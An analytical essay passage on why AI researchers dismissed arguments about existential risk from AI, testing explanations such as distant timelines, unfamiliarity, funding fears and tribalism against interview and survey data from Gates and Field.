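Chapter 6 of Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), "The Not-So-Great Debate", lists objections to worrying about AI. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes his classification of them. Some people deny there is a problem, for example because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. Others accept the problem but argue that nobody can solve it or that other things matter more. The rest propose an instant solution, such as keeping the machine in a box. In an article based on the chapter, Russell wrote that AI researchers' most common reply was perhaps that people can always switch the machine off. He suspected that "tribalism", an urge to defend AI against supposed attacks, was the main reason the AI100 panel had called superhuman robots probably impossible.

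Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, listed about 35 objections and several causes of scepticism, including expertise in the wrong field, ignorance of the literature, exposure only to weak versions of the argument, and conflict of interest. He compared the AI industry's position to that of tobacco companies, which had assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe.

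Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, wrote two papers on the subject in 2018 and summarised them in the institute's *October Newsletter*. One, "Superintelligence skepticism as a political tool", distinguishes scepticism that aims at understanding from scepticism that serves some other purpose. Baum saw hints of the second kind among academics protecting their field and company leaders who might want to avoid regulation, but nothing like the tobacco industry's campaigns.

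Two later studies questioned researchers directly. In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, presented the case for AI risk and asked what they thought of it. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* is Gates's analysis of which interviewees were sympathetic. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 replies. Both came well after 2017, so they are better evidence of how AI researchers tend to think than of what motivated Ng or Brooks.

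### Distance and doubts about useful work

If researchers dismissed the claims because they thought human-level AI was far off, those who expected it latest should have been the least worried, and those who came to expect it sooner should have become more concerned. Both predictions mostly hold. Gates found that almost none of the interviewees were concerned unless they expected general AI to arrive eventually. About a fifth thought it never would, most often because they couldn't see how current progress would lead to it. In Field's survey, 42 percent agreed that such AI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Bengio and Hinton said they became alarmed in 2023 because they had come to expect it sooner.

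A distant date might also be an excuse, since someone who dislikes the idea of dangerous AI can always push the date back. But people making excuses would presumably have found a new one when language models improved, and Bengio and Hinton didn't. Even so, a distant date can't explain every reaction. Hinton was already pessimistic in 2015, when he still thought AI was many decades away. And Littman called the danger science fiction, though a distant date is only a reason to postpone work on it.

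If researchers dismissed the claims because they doubted that useful work was possible, interest should have grown once somebody offered problems to work on. To some extent it did. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir by a machine-learning researcher who believes the risk is real, describes 2016 as the year when colleagues became respectful, after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the first workshop on the subject at a top machine-learning conference. But the respect didn't lead to much interest in the work. When the writer told strangers at conferences about trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say "That's cool" and describe their own research on computer vision or another topic.

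Specialisation probably accounts for much of the silence. In Gates's interviews, 55 researchers discussed whether they would work on the problem. Thirteen were potentially interested, and almost all of these wanted to learn more first or needed a specific question or an incentive. The others said that they had different skills and interests, or that it wasn't their problem to address. The proportion interested was probably lower in the whole group, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments. A researcher who has spent ten years on computer vision needs a strong reason to change subject. This explanation is more mundane than those in the published accounts, and it doesn't explain why some researchers wrote rebuttals.

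### Whether they knew the argument

If researchers dismissed the claims because they were unfamiliar with the argument, they would have misdescribed it, researchers who knew it better would have worried more, and reading it would have changed minds.

The first effect appears in many of the rebuttals from 2014–2017, which answered a claim about malevolent or conscious machines. Field studied the second by asking people how well they knew several terms from safety research. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Twenty-one percent knew it at least fairly well, though the study's abstract gives the impression that this is the share who had heard of it. Fifteen percent of people familiar with scalable oversight agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the rest.

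That comparison is weaker than it looks, because only about 25 people knew scalable oversight well, and the 15 percent of them who agreed were about four people. Field's sample also included around ten safety researchers, who knew the terms best and strongly rejected the idea of simply turning AI off. If all ten were among the 25 and none agreed, then about four of the other 15 did, or 27 percent, which would shrink the gap by nearly half. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers.

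It is also unclear whether people worry because they have read about the subject or read about it because they worry. Gates's data fit at most a weak effect of familiarity. Fifty-five interviewees accepted at some point that very intelligent systems would not do exactly what their designers intended and that this was dangerous. Thirty of them had never heard of AI alignment, the usual name for work on this problem. Many researchers therefore accepted the argument on first hearing it, and those who already knew the subject were only a little more likely to accept it.

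Experiments are a better test of whether reading changes minds. Field randomly assigned each person one of four texts, including an extract from Russell's 2014 comment on Lanier and, as a baseline, a Wired article that mentioned neither general AI nor extinction. People rated Russell's text the most plausible, but no text changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people reached this part of the study, about 22 for each text, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

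A much larger experiment did find an effect. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports on more than 3,000 of the blog's readers, who each read one of four essays on AI risk or an unrelated essay. Their concern rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two-thirds of the increase remained a month later. But the participants were readers of a blog that took AI risk seriously, not AI researchers, and only about 2 percent had never heard of the debate. One commenter suggested that some had reported more concern to be polite to a writer they liked.

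The researchers reported a bigger effect from Gates's interviews. Five to six months later, 51 percent said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said they had done something new at work because of it. An hour with an interviewer who can answer objections may well persuade people more than an essay, though the follow-up question didn't cover which way their beliefs had moved.

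So ignorance of the argument explains many of the bad rebuttals but not most of the disagreement. Norvig had helped write the textbook's passages on wrong objectives, and Dietterich had discussed the subject at length with GiveWell, yet both remained sceptical of an intelligence explosion.

### Another winter, regulation and money

Baum thought that researchers who had lived through an AI winter were the most likely to fear another, so they should have been the most dismissive. Bundy fits this prediction, but Russell, Sutton and Hinton don't. Gates found no clear relation between age and sympathy for the arguments, but the interviewees' average age was about 31, so very few could have worked through a winter. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine-learning authors, people early in their careers were more concerned than senior researchers. This fits Baum's idea, but younger people might worry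 more for many other reasons.

There is some direct evidence that researchers feared for their funding. Yampolskiy co-wrote a 2016 paper on how someone could deliberately build a malevolent AI. He recalls that senior researchers contacted the authors because they worried about the paper's effect on the development and funding of AI research. Bengio had said in 2015 that alarming stories might scare off investors. These fears give researchers a reason to want less talk about the risk, but they could want that and still think the risk was real.

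If the sceptics dismissed the claims because they feared regulation, they should have opposed rules in general. Brooks and Etzioni did object to regulating research, but Etzioni proposed rules for how people use AI, Bishop campaigned against autonomous weapons, and Dietterich supported a treaty to ban them. The sceptics seem to have opposed rules they thought were aimed at an imaginary danger and supported others.

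If commercial interest caused researchers to dismiss the claims, academics should have been less dismissive than people in industry. The table gives average answers from Field's survey, where 1 means strong disagreement and 5 means strong agreement. AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
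|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

People in industry were slightly more inclined to call the risks overstated, while academics were slightly more inclined to call AGI too distant to worry about. The industry group had fewer than 20 people, so differences of 0.2 or 0.3 could easily be due to chance. Gates found no difference in sympathy between academics and people in industry. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, industry researchers were more worried than academics.

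The earlier cases support the same conclusion. Littman, Bundy and Bishop were university professors and dismissed the claims. Legg and Altman ran organisations that depended on building AI, and they had written that it might kill everyone. A survey cited by Baum covered 45 projects to build general AI and found only two dismissive of concerns about its risks.

This evidence does not rule out commercial influence. People who join a firm to build general AI presumably already believe that it is possible. That belief is nearly a prerequisite for concern, so it could hide the effect of their salaries. Many academics also consult for companies, and some hold jobs at both a university and a company. Money may also affect what people say more than what they think. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, although he had spoken frankly with Bostrom in 2015. Commercial interest is a more plausible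 explanation for Zuckerberg's public optimism than for the views of researchers who answered anonymous surveys.

### The field's reputation and its outsiders

If tribalism explains the dismissals, as Russell proposed, researchers should have been more dismissive in public, where they represent the field, than in private. The anonymous 2016 survey fits this, since 70 percent of respondents thought Russell's problem was at least moderately important. So does the story from Asilomar of the postdoc and the professor who hid their interest from each other. But most survey respondents were not the people reporters quoted, so the difference may only reflect whom reporters called. Nobody has compared the same researchers' public and private views.

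Russell himself thought it odd that, under this explanation, the AI100 panel would have been defending AI by claiming that it could never reach its goal. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an article by a researcher with ten years in the field, says that after several disappointed waves of hype, most researchers had narrowed their ambitions to specific tasks such as driving, and had stopped asking what would happen if they replicated human intelligence. If that is right, by 2014 many of them didn't think of human-level AI as their goal, and had nothing to lose by denying that it was possible. This is one person's impression, though it agrees with Russell's memory of his workshop in the late 1990s.

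Distrust of outsiders is easier to test, because Bostrom and Russell made much the same argument. If researchers were mainly objecting to a philosopher, they should have listened to the co-author of their own textbook. According to the memoir *Diary of a Doomer*, machine-learning researchers dismissed Bostrom's book as "philosophy" and then wrote Russell off as "GOFAI" (good old-fashioned AI, the approaches that came before machine learning). By that account, they changed who counted as an outsider to include him. The memoir isn't wholly reliable, since it says Hinton played down the risk along with LeCun and Bengio, when in 2015 he put himself in the "hopeless" camp. Researchers may instead have found the argument weak whoever made it, and "GOFAI" may just have been a rude way of saying so.

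The timing also supports this explanation, since colleagues became more respectful after "Concrete Problems" described accidents in machine learning terms and left out superintelligence. But the paper neither came from outsiders nor sounded like science fiction, so the timing can't show which of the two had mattered more. The paper also gave researchers problems to work on, which had been missing for those who doubted that the work was useful.

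### Present harms

If researchers dismissed the claims because they thought present harms mattered more, we would expect them to have talked about those harms and, where they could, worked on them. Bishop and Sharkey did both. Ng talked about unemployment but worked on speech recognition. Among Gates's 97 interviewees, 17 mentioned that misuse of AI worried them more than machines with the wrong goals, and 11 mentioned that general AI was less dangerous than other large risks to humanity. So some researchers held this view, but far from all.

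Most AI researchers worked on neither present harms nor distant ones. Work on biased algorithms wasn't what kept the strangers in *Diary of a Doomer* from thinking about extinction. Putting present harms first also doesn't require a low estimate of the risk, because someone can think that AI has a 5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and still prefer to work on the dangers of existing weapons. A focus on present harms therefore explains Bengio's position in 2016 much better than that of Brooks, who thought there was almost nothing to worry about.

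### The sceptics' objection to these accounts

A sceptic could fairly complain that people who accept the risk wrote most of these accounts and treated disagreement as a defect to explain. Yampolskiy, the clearest example, called people who reject even the risks of existing systems "deniers", compared their influence to that of climate denial, and recommended education as the solution. He wrote that it is difficult for "a sharp mind" to study the best literature and remain unconvinced. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats scientists who think something dangerous is safe as a familiar case of delusion. Its examples include Thomas Midgley, who poisoned himself with lead that he insisted was harmless.

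Yampolskiy's list of causes is also very hard to refute. By that list, sceptics from other fields are non-experts, those who build AI have the wrong expertise, those who haven't read the literature are ignorant, and those who have read it may have misunderstood it or have a conflict of interest. No sceptic could therefore count as evidence that informed people disagree for good reasons. Yampolskiy did call the sceptics smart and ethical, and he accepted that doubt about future superintelligent systems was more reasonable than doubt about present ones, because nobody can test the future systems yet.

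Yampolskiy also dismissed opinions from web developers. One of them, Maciej Cegłowski, had given a long sceptical talk in 2016, and Yampolskiy called several of its arguments too weak to describe. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) handled the same talk better, by separating whether the core idea was right from how people on each side behave. Researchers who ignored Bostrom because he was a philosopher made the same mistake as Yampolskiy.

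The objection applies to the data too. Gates wanted to learn which researchers to approach about safety work. Asked about the invitation, Gates said that it didn't mention AI safety, but that few people responded and those who did tended to be "friendly". The ERA fellowship in Cambridge, a programme for people working on AI risk, paid for Field's survey. Field sensibly took the survey's nine statements from objections that researchers had raised in Gates's interviews. But Field also suggested that scepticism might come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, which a correlation of −0.23 only weakly supports.

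### The same tests for believers

Funding does not explain the earliest concern about AI risk, which came before the money. Omohundro published his paper in 2008, years before Musk's grants. Money could have influenced people who joined later. Yampolskiy acknowledged that he would benefit if AI safety flourished, but Dietterich accepted a grant and kept his doubts.

Social circle and self-selection are more serious problems. The safety researchers in Field's study overwhelmingly rejected the idea that catastrophic risks were overstated, but most were fellows of the same programme, and few people would choose such a career unless they already took the risk seriously. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right. AI researchers are self-selected too. People convinced that human-level AI would be a disaster are less likely to spend a career building it, though Hinton is an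 exception. This would make the field look more relaxed than an equally well-informed group of outsiders.

Critics have also suggested motives for the worry. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang connected it with the culture of Silicon Valley. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replied that the idea came from Bostrom in Oxford and Yudkowsky, probably then in Chicago, and that technology companies took it up later. That is mostly right, though Omohundro was working in Palo Alto. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that stories about superintelligence serve political purposes and have led governments to focus on speculative future systems. *Diary of a Doomer* answers the cruder charge that the worry is a corporate scam by pointing out that people worried about AI safety before DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Companies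 can still find the worry convenient, even if it is sincere and much older than they are.

### Why a motive doesn't settle the question

Rejecting an argument because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. May, in *Why smart people make weak arguments*, suspects some critics of today's AI of motivated reasoning but adds that this doesn't refute their arguments. A motive does affect how much to trust someone's word. Suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance that a technology is dangerous, and you ask an expert who would call it safe 90 percent of the time if it was safe and 30 percent of the time if it was dangerous. If she calls it safe, your estimate should fall to about 8 percent. If her employer would make her call it safe whatever the truth, her assurance is worthless and your estimate should stay at 20 percent. It should not rise, because a worthless assurance is not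 evidence of danger.

This matters most for claims that rest on an expert's judgement, such as Ng's guess that human-level AI was hundreds of years away. Readers couldn't check that guess, so they had good reason to ask what might have influenced it. But they could check Omohundro's reasoning about the chess robot, or Norvig's comparison with the US Constitution, for mistakes without knowing anything about either man's income or friends.
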